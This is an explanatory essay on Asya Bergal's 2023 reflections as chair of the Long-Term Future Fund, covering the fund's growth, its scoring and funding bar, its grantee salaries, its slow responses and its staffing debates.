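# Asya Bergal's Reflections on Grantmaking at the Long-Term Future Fund

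## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and what does Bergal's post say about it?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a donor-supported fund that made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of its grants were small, and many went to individuals. It opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. A small group of fund managers, most of whom worked on it only a few hours a week, evaluated applications and recommended which ones to fund.

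The LTFF was one of four funds at EA Funds; the others covered global development, animal welfare and the infrastructure of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Funds announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) that it would become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations.

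The fund's name refers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that future people could vastly outnumber those alive today, so the harm from a disaster that ended or permanently crippled civilisation would go far beyond the immediate deaths. In *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!* (2020), an online question-and-answer session, the fund's managers named AI and pandemics as their chief concerns. But a commenter there sorted the grants made up to then and found that AI had received more than half of the money, and about 19 times as much as pandemics.

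Asya Bergal became a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in June 2020, while she was a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. She became chair in February 2021. On 2 August 2023, she announced that she was stepping down in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had failed the previous November, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of longtermist projects. More people then sought money from the LTFF, while less money was available.

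The post opens with a short history of the fund and an account of its impact, then turns to longer reflections on scale and transparency. An early draft gave the unintended impression that Bergal thought badly of the fund, and in the published version she says her best guess is that it was, and still is, "pretty (positively) impactful". On scale, she argues that the part-time managers did not stay fast and reliable as applications multiplied, and she accepts a fair share of the blame. On transparency, she explains why she stopped requiring detailed public reports and why some grants are no longer made public.

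Bergal adds that most of her criticisms concern applicants' experience and not the quality of the grants, "which I have no particular reason to think has declined". The post has no data on how grants turned out, either before or after the fund grew.

### Growth

In 2019 and 2020, the fund gave away about $450,000 in each of its three yearly grant rounds. Bergal compares 2020 with the period from March 2022 to March 2023. The last column and last two rows of the table below are calculated from her figures.

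| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 | 4.2 times |
| Grants | 34 | 263 | 7.7 times |
| Total awarded | about $1.3M | about $9.1M | 7 times |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% | nearly double |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 | slightly lower |

The average grant size hardly changed, so the fund grew by making many more small grants. The share of applications funded doubled, perhaps because the applications got better or because the managers became less strict, but the totals don't show which. In spring 2021, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021) attributed the growth in spending to more good applications and to changes in applicants' salaries. But longtermist money was unusually plentiful for much of 2022, until FTX failed, and plentiful money makes it easier to approve grants.

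### From three rounds a year to rolling applications

Bergal calls the move to rolling applications the biggest change she pushed for as chair. She believes the idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who had been a guest manager of the fund in spring 2021.

Under the old system, people could apply at any time, but the managers reviewed applications only about every four months. *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open until June 12th* (2020) warned that anyone who missed that date would wait about four months for a reply. The managers made exceptions for urgent applications, but were less likely to fund them. The payout report *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* lists four grants made outside the regular schedule and eight from the round itself. Jonas Vollmer (2021), who then ran EA Funds, ended the rounds on 17 June 2021 in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* and promised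 decisions on most applications within 21 days.

Bergal guesses that the change gave the fund's impact "a pretty big boost" because it brought in what she calls counterfactual grant opportunities, meaning projects that would have gone unfunded without the LTFF. For example, a graduate who has to accept or decline a job by the end of the month might prefer to spend half a year on a research project. If no funder will decide before then, the graduate takes the job without applying, whereas a funder that is always open gets to consider the project. Bergal says that other funders either had no rolling applications or supported a narrower range of work, so many of these people had nowhere else to apply. Funding them changes what they do, while making a grant that another funder would have made anyway mostly saves that funder money.

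A little direct evidence supports this. Josh Jacobson, who had received money from the fund, commented under Vollmer's announcement that he knew people who would have applied but found no round open, and who moved on to work they considered less valuable. Nobody seems to have counted such cases. The switch also cannot explain all of the growth, because good applications were already increasing before it. In the same spring 2021 post that defended the higher spending, the estimate of what the fund could spend that year without lowering its standards had risen from $2 million to between $4 million and $8 million.

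Anyone could apply, but applicants did not all have the same chance. Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, commented under Bergal's post that managers with little time relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. In her experience, the fund easily found effective altruists to support but was much less likely to notice promising people the managers did not already know. Rolling applications help graduates with deadlines much more than they help strangers whose work takes a long time to assess.

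### Bergal's case that the fund did good

Much of Bergal's case rests on how the fund differed from other funders. Bergal says it was one of the first to make small grants to individuals, and that it became the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker, open to any kind of project on any date. Other accounts support the first claim. When the managers closed the fund, they recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that few others had been making grants in AI safety in 2017. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, explained in the 2020 question-and-answer session that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area and later Bergal's employer, very rarely made grants below about $300,000. He added that ordinary donors often avoided individuals and young organisations because gifts to them were not tax-deductible. Donations through EA Funds to such recipients were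 tax-deductible, and its managers knew enough people to get references quickly.

That establishes that the fund was doing something unusual. Whether it did it well depends on the grants, and here Bergal names some public grantees that she thinks stand out:

- Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events
- AXRP, a podcast of long interviews with AI safety researchers
- Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety
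- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds
- David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety
- Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend
- SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors

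Bergal used her own judgement to pick these names in hindsight from hundreds of grants, and she does not say what each one achieved or what would have happened without the money. A short list of successes is still relevant evidence, because the managers described their approach as hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. A handful of outstanding grants could therefore justify the whole portfolio, but judging whether they did requires an estimate of how large the successes were, which Bergal does not attempt.

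### Outside reviews of the grants

The most systematic outside check predates most of the work Bergal describes. At Ozzie Gooen's suggestion, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each of them on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong, and judged each grant against its stated purpose. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

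| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they account for 41 percent of the money. Sempere himself gives a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. Very little information was available on another six grants. When he followed up on some grantees with no visible results, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six grants had gone well, the 48 percent would rise to 74 percent.

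Sempere found the result a little disappointing, but thought it might also mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. His categories can't show whether it was, because "more successful than expected" covers both a modest project that went slightly better than planned and a project that changed the field. The difference between those is most of what matters in hits-based giving. The table is better evidence of how well the managers predicted outcomes. Of the 17 grants he could assess, six beat expectations and six fell short, which is roughly what one would hope to see if the managers were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic.

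Robert Miles is on Bergal's list and is one of the two grantees whose assessments Sempere published. The fund gave Miles $39,000 in 2019, when the videos on his channel averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or shift opinion more widely. The only evidence of those effects is people's impressions. Habryka, who recommended a second grant of $60,000, wrote in the September 2020 report that he would not be surprised if more than 15 percent of the people who had come across AI alignment in the past year had found it through Miles's channel.

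The other published assessment concerns $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, and there Sempere relied largely on the organiser's own account.

All of these grants predate Bergal's arrival, and the fund changed a lot afterwards. The April 2019 round was also unusually controversial. Vollmer said in the 2020 session that he thought some of its grants had not been good, and that the fund had since made many improvements. Sempere's numbers may therefore understate how well the later grants did, but they may also overstate it, because by 2022 the fund was making far more grants with less discussion of each.

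The evidence for the later period is much thinner. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and decided to give it half the budget of a new fund of its own. It said the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, plenty of room for more money, and no clearly better rival in its area. It also criticised the LTFF's slow replies and thin written reasoning. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it assessed that year, much of it on planning and correspondence. Its favourable verdict concerns how the fund chose grants and how it compared with the alternatives, and it did not publish a tally of what grantees had gone on to do.

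A harsher review came from a forum user who went through the grants database. *Review of past grants* centres on $100,000 that Lone Pine Games received in July 2022 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. The grant's main evaluator replied in the comments that the lack of output made it a bad grant in retrospect and that he probably would not make it again. He had approved it at the peak of the FTX-era abundance, when good opportunities were extremely hard to find, which lends some support to the idea that standards had loosened. He also said that failure was the default outcome for such early projects. The reviewer mentioned numerous other cases, many of them worse, but any risky portfolio will contain some failures,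 and these cases do not establish a failure rate without a count of the successes.

The fund never produced such a count. Grantees had to submit progress reports, but the managers examined past work in detail only when someone applied for a renewal. They said in the 2020 session that many grants were too small to be worth evaluating closely. When critics raised the matter again in the video-game discussion, one person suggested that 2 to 8 percent of the fund's budget would be reasonable to spend on evaluation. Two percent of an average $35,000 grant is $700, which is enough for a quick search like Sempere's but not for a serious attempt to find out what would have happened without the money.

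## How did the fund judge applications, and where did it set its funding bar?

Bergal says little about how the managers chose which grants to make. The fullest account is *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post for donors. In it, Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, a fund manager, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, describe a scoring system with a single pass mark, called the funding bar, which rose when money was short.

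### From application to decision

The managers first looked over applications quickly and rejected some without a full evaluation, which they called desk rejection. The only published evidence of this step is a pair of acceptance rates in *April 2023*, a payout report covering January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The rate was 50.0 percent without desk rejections and 37.4 percent with them, which implies that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications. Both rates are higher than the 30 percent calculated from Bergal's totals for March 2022 to March 2023. The report's monthly averages imply nearly 1,200 applications for 327 grants, or about 28 percent, so its acceptance rates probably exclude withdrawn and pending applications.

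The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. If the average exceeded the bar, the fund approved the grant. The investigator also adjusted the applicant's budget where necessary, and the chair and Parikh then reviewed the size of the grant.

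The managers gave different accounts of how many people scored each application when they answered public questions in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023, cited by forum username). Zhang said that about two or three people rated each application. Habryka said that in the vast majority of cases one manager evaluated the application and the chair then did a sanity check, which agrees with Bergal's post. The two accounts are compatible if Zhang was counting the chair. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, added that more people scored an application when it was close to the bar or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

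When several managers voted, averaging their scores favoured applications that one of them loved. A grant scored 5, 2 and 2 would average 3.0 and pass the August 2023 bar of 2.9, while a grant that all three managers scored at 2.8 would fail. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explained in the next payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024*, that the fund leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. They thought that one person's excitement was a better sign of a possible big success than mild approval from everybody.

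Their example is a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs websites for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two colleagues who looked at it closely doubted that it met the funding bar. Some managers worried that the group had taken on too many projects, and that newcomers who discovered the field through its websites might be unimpressed. The grant went to a vote and passed.

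### What a score meant

In comments under the August 2023 post, managers explained that a score of zero was supposed to mean a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score that the project would do harm. In practice, they used the scale differently. When one manager mildly suspected that a project was harmful, they would usually give it a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another would give a negative score and offer to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

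That difference in habit could decide a vote. If two managers give a grant 4 and a third gives it 1, the average is 3.0. If the third gives it −1 instead, the average is 2.3, which is below both of the bars the fund used in 2023. The fund briefly tried weighted voting and abandoned it, though the manager who mentioned this had forgotten why.

Scores were precise only near the funding bar. Zhang and Parikh wrote that managers generally tried to estimate the probability that a grant would reach the threshold, rather than its expected cost-effectiveness. Once an application was clearly good enough, managers had little reason to decide whether it deserved 3.8 or 4.3. This saves time when the only decision is yes or no, but it makes the order of the top grants unreliable, and a grant that scored 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one that scored 2.

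In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), the forum version of the payout report, one manager guessed that colleagues made back-of-the-envelope estimates for only 5 to 20 percent of grants. Managers often handled many similar applications, so one estimate could cover a whole class, such as independent researchers. Another manager compared each application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth funding. If an application cost three times as much, this manager asked whether it would do more good than three breakeven grants.

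When managers made numerical estimates for a grant, the estimates were rough. Parikh approved $72,827 for Conjecture, an AI company, to hold a safety workshop with researchers in Japan. He had doubts about the company's leadership and suspected that the grant might free up the company's own money for less valuable work. Because of these concerns, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but he said this discount was not particularly reliable.

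### Two grants and the reasoning behind them

The April 2023 payout report shows how much room the system left for personal judgement. In one write-up, Habryka recommended $220,000 to pay Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, for a year. Turner planned to work on shard theory, which concerns how rewards during training shape a system's values, and to look inside trained systems to see how they make decisions. The fund had already given Turner three individual grants totalling $91,500, and $115,411 for a team project.

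Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's research, but he called the grants to Turner probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work within an approach Habryka expected to be fruitless, and had found more there than Habryka thought possible. Habryka thought it was more important to reward someone who had proved him partly wrong than to fund work whose effects he could already predict.

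This is a sensible way for a funder to guard against its own blind spots, especially in a young field where experts disagree about what will work. But it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Habryka said he lacked the space to explain how Turner's work had changed his mind, so a donor who shared his original doubts about the research would have to take his word for it.

In February 2022, the fund gave the founders of Manifold Markets $200,000 to pay three people for four months to build the site, a prediction market that uses play money. This was Zhang's first substantial grant investigation. In the write-up, Zhang argued mainly that three engineers good enough for Google would spend their time on effective altruist projects, and that the movement lacked close-knit software teams. Zhang did not base the decision on the value of prediction markets.

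Zhang felt shaky about the grant when recommending it but later felt really good about it. In a note added in June 2023, Zhang was less sure. Zhang wrote that the team was doing as well as expected or somewhat better, and that many people found the site useful. But investors now valued start-ups less, and effective altruist funders had lost so much money that $200,000 was "arguably much more costly now than a year ago". Zhang was still broadly glad that Manifold existed, and two months later Bergal included the grant in her list of outstanding grants.

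Zhang's second thoughts were mostly about the grant's cost. The managers had judged it against what else $200,000 could fund in early 2022, when more money was available. By mid-2023, the same sum would have paid for projects that the fund was now rejecting. A grant could therefore look worse later even when the project had gone well, though this doesn't make the original decision unreasonable.

### How much depended on the person scoring

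Managers disagreed about kinds of grants as well as individual projects. Eth thought the fund had made too many biology grants and tended to score them lower than colleagues did. Habryka guessed that the most controversial grants were those that might cause bad publicity and those meant to help people think better. When advertising for a new chair, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) admitted to "significant strategic confusion", with disagreements about how much to focus on AI and whether money was better spent on independent research than on established organisations.

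With so few scorers, these differences could affect an application near the bar about as much as changes in the bar over time. If one manager scored an application, replacing them with a colleague who was a point more generous would raise its score by a full point, more than the 0.9 between the lowest and highest bars for which the fund published numbers. With three scorers, the same replacement would raise the average by a third of a point, almost as much as the bar's rise from 2.5 to 2.9.

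The chair's check should have caught some of the more extreme scores, and managers could ask outside experts for advice. But managers sometimes relied on that advice instead of their own judgement. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who is also on Bergal's list, after engaging "relatively little" with the main research programme. The programme was very technical and he hadn't found anyone who could explain it simply, so he relied mainly on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

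The fund did consider a more systematic way to judge applications. Its job advertisement describes an imaginary day on which the new chair studies a more quantitative method. A rough model suggests that this method would be slightly better than the existing one, but the chair finds a flaw in the model and worries about the drawbacks of switching. Three years later, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gave the fund's dependence on "particular people's judgement" as the main reason for not passing the fund's name to a new team.

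### Deciding how much to pay

After deciding to support someone, managers had to choose an amount. In an appendix to the April 2023 report, Parikh described a common rule of thumb, used especially for new and unproven grantees, of paying about 70 percent of what the person would earn for similar work in industry.

For an applicant who could earn $120,000 in an industry job where they lived, the benchmark was $84,000. If they asked for $80,000, the manager would pay that. If they asked for $120,000, the manager would consider reducing the amount, depending on factors such as their track record. The manager might increase a request for $50,000, but managers were more willing to reduce requests than to increase them.

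The managers wanted to pay enough that good researchers would not feel forced into industry, but not so much that the fund attracted people looking for easy money. Parikh pointed out that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that a grant came without health insurance, an office or much security.

A commenter asked why the fund didn't use academic salaries as its benchmark, since so many grantees did academic-style research. One reply was that universities also offer professors prestige and tenure, whereas the fund could offer only money. The managers had debated the same question. Zhang explained that 70 percent of an industry salary was far more than most doctoral students receive, so paying them that much would be expensive and look odd. But paying them the normal student rate would leave them worse off than other grantees whose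 work might be less valuable.

Habryka began to doubt the rule after FTX collapsed. He was undecided, but thought it plausible that the fund should pay substantially less and accept losing talented people, so that its projects could better survive sudden losses of funding. High stipends also left less money for other grants, which helped push up the bar for other applicants.

### The rising bar, 2022 to 2023

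The fund raised its funding bar twice in less than a year. A hypothetical application that three managers scored at 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 would average 2.5.

| Period | Bar | Result for an average of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | Passes comfortably |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Lands exactly on the bar, and so just misses if the average has to exceed it |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Fails |

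Zhang said that in 2021 and 2022 the managers tried to keep their bar level with Open Philanthropy's, as part of a shared standard for longtermist funders. They raised it at the end of 2022 because the whole field had less money. Bergal calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year, assuming that the managers had scored consistently. That is a big assumption, because when the bar was 2.0 they had little reason to distinguish carefully between a 2.4 and a 2.6.

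By the middle of 2023, the fund was unsure it could pay for all the applications that passed its bar. Bergal reported that it had put on hold about 40 percent of these grants, those closest to the bar, while it looked for money. She expected to make several of them after the fundraising. Until then, the fund was in effect using a higher bar than the official one, and not every applicant knew. One person commented on the forum that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice since, and could not tell whether their application was on hold. A manager apologised for missing the emails.

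### How money set the bar

To show donors what their money would buy, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down. The score at which the money ran out was the bar the fund could afford. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from different parts of the list, and Zhang altered and combined them to create fictional grants. Each row below shows what the fund could add with a given six-month budget.

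| Money for six months | Bar | Examples of extra grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | Four months' funding for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety organisation ($40,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety ($7,500); a year for a researcher with a machine learning doctorate to try a new way of interpreting language models ($120,000) |
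| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000); two weeks' work on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science graduate to try a new research area, after an earlier grant produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly important ($2,000) |

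The $100,000 row is mostly a thought experiment, because Zhang and Parikh expected many managers to quit if they had so little to give away. Some managers would also have refused to fund any work on biological risks at that level.

The bar depended heavily on donations because the fund did not try to save money from one year to the next. If donations were unexpectedly high, it would look for more applications and lower the bar. If they were low, it would raise the bar or send applicants elsewhere, so the same project might pass one year and fail the next. Zhang and Parikh argued that they had no special expertise in when to spend, and that donors could invest unspent money better than the fund could. But they said they would never fund a project they expected to do more harm than good, however much money they had.

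When its bar was 2.0, the fund never spent $7.5 million in six months because it did not receive enough applications above that level. By 2023 it was receiving more and better applications, so returning to the old bar would have cost more than it used to.

The list is a rough guide because it depends on scores that were imprecise away from the bar. Zhang and Parikh warned that the ranking probably did not match any one manager's views very well. They also left out most of what they knew about each applicant, which was a large part of what they judged, so it is hard to see why some of the fictional grants rank above others.

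Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, who is about to graduate or has recently graduated from an Ivy League or comparable university and wants six to twelve months of funding for a research project. A fairly prominent mentor is excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant may have joined an effective altruism group and shows above-average but not exceptional ability. Stronger results or unusual talent would help, while signs of dishonesty or reckless behaviour would count against the applicant.

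Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The fund would therefore have accepted it before November 2022 and rejected it afterwards. With the extra money it had in the earlier period, the fund had made many speculative grants to young people whose proposals the managers did not find especially convincing.

### The bar after August 2023

According to Zhang and colleagues, the funding bar kept rising until around September 2023. New donations, which Open Philanthropy matched, then let the fund lower it by mid-2024 to roughly its early-2023 level, which would be about 2.5. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund accepted 19.3 percent of all applications, or 23.7 percent excluding desk rejections, about half the rates in the previous report.

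The managers held some fields to a higher standard than others. By 2024 they had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, because other organisations were now funding more of it. They still liked the research, but also wanted to encourage work on other approaches.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published another list of fictionalised cases it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They ranged from $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to do research at weekends to $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The list gives no numerical bar, and a reader complained that it did not show which cases the fund had accepted.

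Many of these applicants sound stronger than the graduate Zhang described the year before. One had advised government agencies and companies on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and several had published in major journals or at major conferences. The fund may have raised its bar again, or its applicants may have become more experienced. These descriptions are also more flattering than Zhang's, so it is risky to read much into the comparison.

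After that, the fund published little about its threshold. In *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* (2025), a forum discussion from August, Parikh said the managers still looked at a range of longtermist work and funded whatever seemed most promising, but that only a small amount went to projects outside AI and biosecurity. When the managers closed the fund a year later, they had about $3.7 million left and expected to spend it without significantly lowering their bar.

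## Why did the fund become slow and publish less?

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal reports that applicants waited a median of 29 days to hear back between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though she warns that this number is very unstable.

A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of applicants waited much longer than everyone else. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, if 90 waited 30 days on average, the other ten would have to wait about nine months on average to bring the mean up to 54 days. This pattern fits Bergal's statement that the fund took a very long time to answer a small number of applications.

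Her two figures cover different periods, so part of the gap could reflect changes over time. The managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which is also part of EA Funds, gave both figures for a single period in a March 2024 payout report, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, with a median of 27 days and a mean of 42. For grants they had paid out, the median was 57 days, which may include time spent arranging payment. Quick rejections probably lowered the overall median, and if the same was true at the LTFF, many of its successful applicants waited well over 29 days. Esben Kran, a forum user, asked twice for the LTFF's response times for accepted applications, in a comment on Bergal's post and in the fund's September 2023 question-and-answer session, but nobody replied.

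Bergal says the fund could not reliably meet applicants' deadlines. The application form used to say that the fund "may or may not" have the capacity to meet them. She decided this warning was too weak and changed the form to encourage people with urgent requests to apply to other funders as well. She still thought they should apply to the LTFF, because the managers did answer many of them in time.

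A month later, in a question-and-answer session run by Linch and colleagues, commenter Ryan Carey pointed out that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. He understood that applicants could pass the promised date, send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening. Bergal agreed that the outdated promise was "real bad".

Parikh thought Carey was too harsh in saying the fund did not "have it together". Parikh had heard similar complaints about all the established effective altruist funders, and doubted that Open Philanthropy was generally faster. Abraham Rowe, an experienced nonprofit fundraiser, guessed that traditional funders take three to six months on average, and that replying in two months is faster than about 80 percent of them. These impressions make it plausible that the LTFF was quicker than most funders, but they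 don't answer Carey's complaint about the broken promise, since an applicant who expects a reply in four months can plan for it. Zhang sided with Carey, and admitted to often feeling disorganised at a basic level as a fund manager.

### How the work piled up

Bergal traces the delays to the fund's staffing. Its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs, and she suspected their hours were falling. The fund asked for at least five hours, but in practice people worked less. Habryka estimated the whole team's time at about 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 1,800 working hours a year each, that is 2,700 hours, or about three hours for each of the 878 applications the fund received in the year to March 2023. In that time the managers had to read the application, check references, score it and write to the applicant.

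For comparison, Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. By his figures, the LTFF made about three times as many grants per person. Open Philanthropy's grants were far larger, which explains some of the difference.

The fund managers had no line manager, so Bergal could not count on them to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines, and she says this applied "chiefly" to herself. Under the old fixed rounds, managers could set aside one busy stretch every few months. Rolling applications gave each manager a steady stream of separate deadlines, which are harder to fit around another job. When a commenter suggested automatic reminders, Zhang replied that the fund already had them. Zhang thought the problem was that ignoring one deadline makes it easier to ignore the next.

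Managers also kept leaving, usually to concentrate on their other work. Matt Wage, the previous chair, and Helen Toner left during Bergal's time. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan joined as permanent managers and later left, as did various temporary guest managers. Bergal says the time she spent on each application as chair was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. So when an experienced manager left, the fund lost that person's hours, and Bergal had to spend more time on applications handled by newer evaluators.

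Those hours were scarce because most decisions went through the chair. Bergal assigned applications, gave the second opinion on most of them, and tracked deadlines. When she joined, the chair had been "just a slightly special fund manager" who handed out the work, but as chair she felt she was "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members rarely spoke to one another. She also worked at Open Philanthropy, and Zhang attributed some of the fund's dysfunction to her uncertainty about which job did more good.

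FTX then collapsed, leaving the fund with more applicants and less money, so each decision was harder and had higher stakes. Eth noted that with a higher funding bar, borderline cases were choices between more valuable grants, so managers deliberated longer. At least one manager was also overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. Kagan says she left the fund because the collapse left her without the time, as she was on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. Applications the fund had put on hold for lack of money waited even longer, while Zhang prioritized fundraising over answering applicants.

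Commenters disagreed about how much of the fund's trouble to blame on FTX. Habryka thought it unfair to judge the fund on such an unprecedented shock, since its grant volume had grown about fivefold in one to two years. Another commenter replied that growth lasting that long is not a temporary surge, and that the managers should have adapted at some point. Figures in the April 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues support the second view. The fund averaged 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, and most of the rise from 35 to 69 came before FTX failed in November 2022.

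Bergal describes herself as arguably the person most responsible for the fund working well, and definitely the one most responsible for the increase in applications. She does not use FTX as an excuse. She apologises to the affected applicants, especially those to whom the fund had given false expectations about its speed.

The managers' experience also got worse. Bergal says the fund's culture went from a "lively epistemic forum", where people debated grants, to a "solitary grantmaking machine". In September 2023, Habryka said the managers had been too overwhelmed in recent months to discuss grants much, so disagreements had little chance to surface. That removed one of the checks on individual judgement and may also have made it easier for managers to leave.

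### Bergal's remedies

Bergal lists several ways to fix the delays. The fund could hire more managers or a full-time chair. It could let several senior managers check their junior colleagues' work, so that one person did not delay everything. More drastically, it could return to fixed rounds or become a collection of independent regrantors, people who each have a budget and choose which projects to fund. She planned to spend her remaining time on hiring and leave any major restructuring to her successor. By September, however, she said the fund should return to rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, above all a chair, within a few months.

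Rounds would have made the work easier to plan, but probably would not have made replies faster. Under the old four-month cycle, someone who applied at a random moment waited two months on average just for the review to begin, which is already longer than the 54-day mean that people were complaining about. With rounds, applicants would have known roughly when to expect an answer, but the fund would have lost the urgent projects that rolling applications had brought in.

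Joel Becker, himself a regrantor, asked why the LTFF struggled to recruit when others did not. He had heard a rumour that the FTX Future Fund had 100 to 200 regrantors and grant recommenders, and Manifund, a newer grantmaking platform, had 16. Bergal replied that the jobs were very different, because regrantors choose the grants that excite them and work when they like, while LTFF managers have to get through whatever applications arrive. Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF but was now a regrantor at Manifund. Bergal thought the LTFF could copy this model and might find it more sustainable, but guessed that it would then miss some good grants that come through its open application form. Another commenter had heard from someone at Manifund that it was easy to find volunteers but harder to get them to give the money out.

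That left ordinary hiring, which had been difficult for years, especially in technical AI alignment. The best candidates usually preferred to do their own research, and Bergal was not convinced that they should give up time for grantmaking, which she admits made her bad at persuading people to join. Past experience had made her reluctant to hire weaker candidates. In the comments, she explained that weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought would be really good, or missed a reason why a grant would be bad. She often could not tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she felt compelled to read the whole application herself, which made the slowest part of the process even slower.

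### Should less expert people evaluate grants?

Kagan drew nearly the opposite lesson from her time at the fund. She wanted EA Funds to hire managers with more time and less expertise, and to give them more training and support. In her account, the existing managers had a fair amount of power but very little time and little guidance. She thought their reliance on personal networks made the funding insular, and their lack of time made it unambitious. Because a new organisation with a large budget or an unfamiliar idea about how to do good takes a long time to assess, the managers found it easier to fund individuals and relied more on Open Philanthropy's opinion of a person or organisation. After FTX, she became sceptical of a system that moved money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision, so she did not return.

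Kagan and Bergal disagree less than it appears. Bergal had tried adding weaker evaluators to a part-time team whose chair had no time to train them, whereas Kagan was proposing full-time staff with proper support. Bergal's remark that experienced evaluators needed much less checking supports Kagan's case, since full-time staff would gain that experience faster. But time alone might not teach someone to judge a technical research proposal. Kagan thought a fair number of people could do the job well, though she acknowledged that she had never done the hiring.

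Becker proposed a way to use junior evaluators without sending everything to the chair. The evaluators would get extra training in how grants can do harm and would rate each application for that risk. A senior manager would check any risky grant they wanted to make, while low-risk grants would go ahead without further review. The system could be reversed if missing a great grant was worse than making a bad one.

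This would save the chair a lot of time, but only if junior evaluators could recognise a risky grant. Parikh said that quite a few grants that seem marginal to some managers seem harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. A junior evaluator could therefore rate such a grant as low-risk, and nobody senior would see it. The managers could have tested this by having juniors rate old applications and comparing their ratings with the original decisions. Parikh said that hiring people he was less excited about had made him less keen to hire more candidates close to the hiring bar, but keener to create junior positions with more management.

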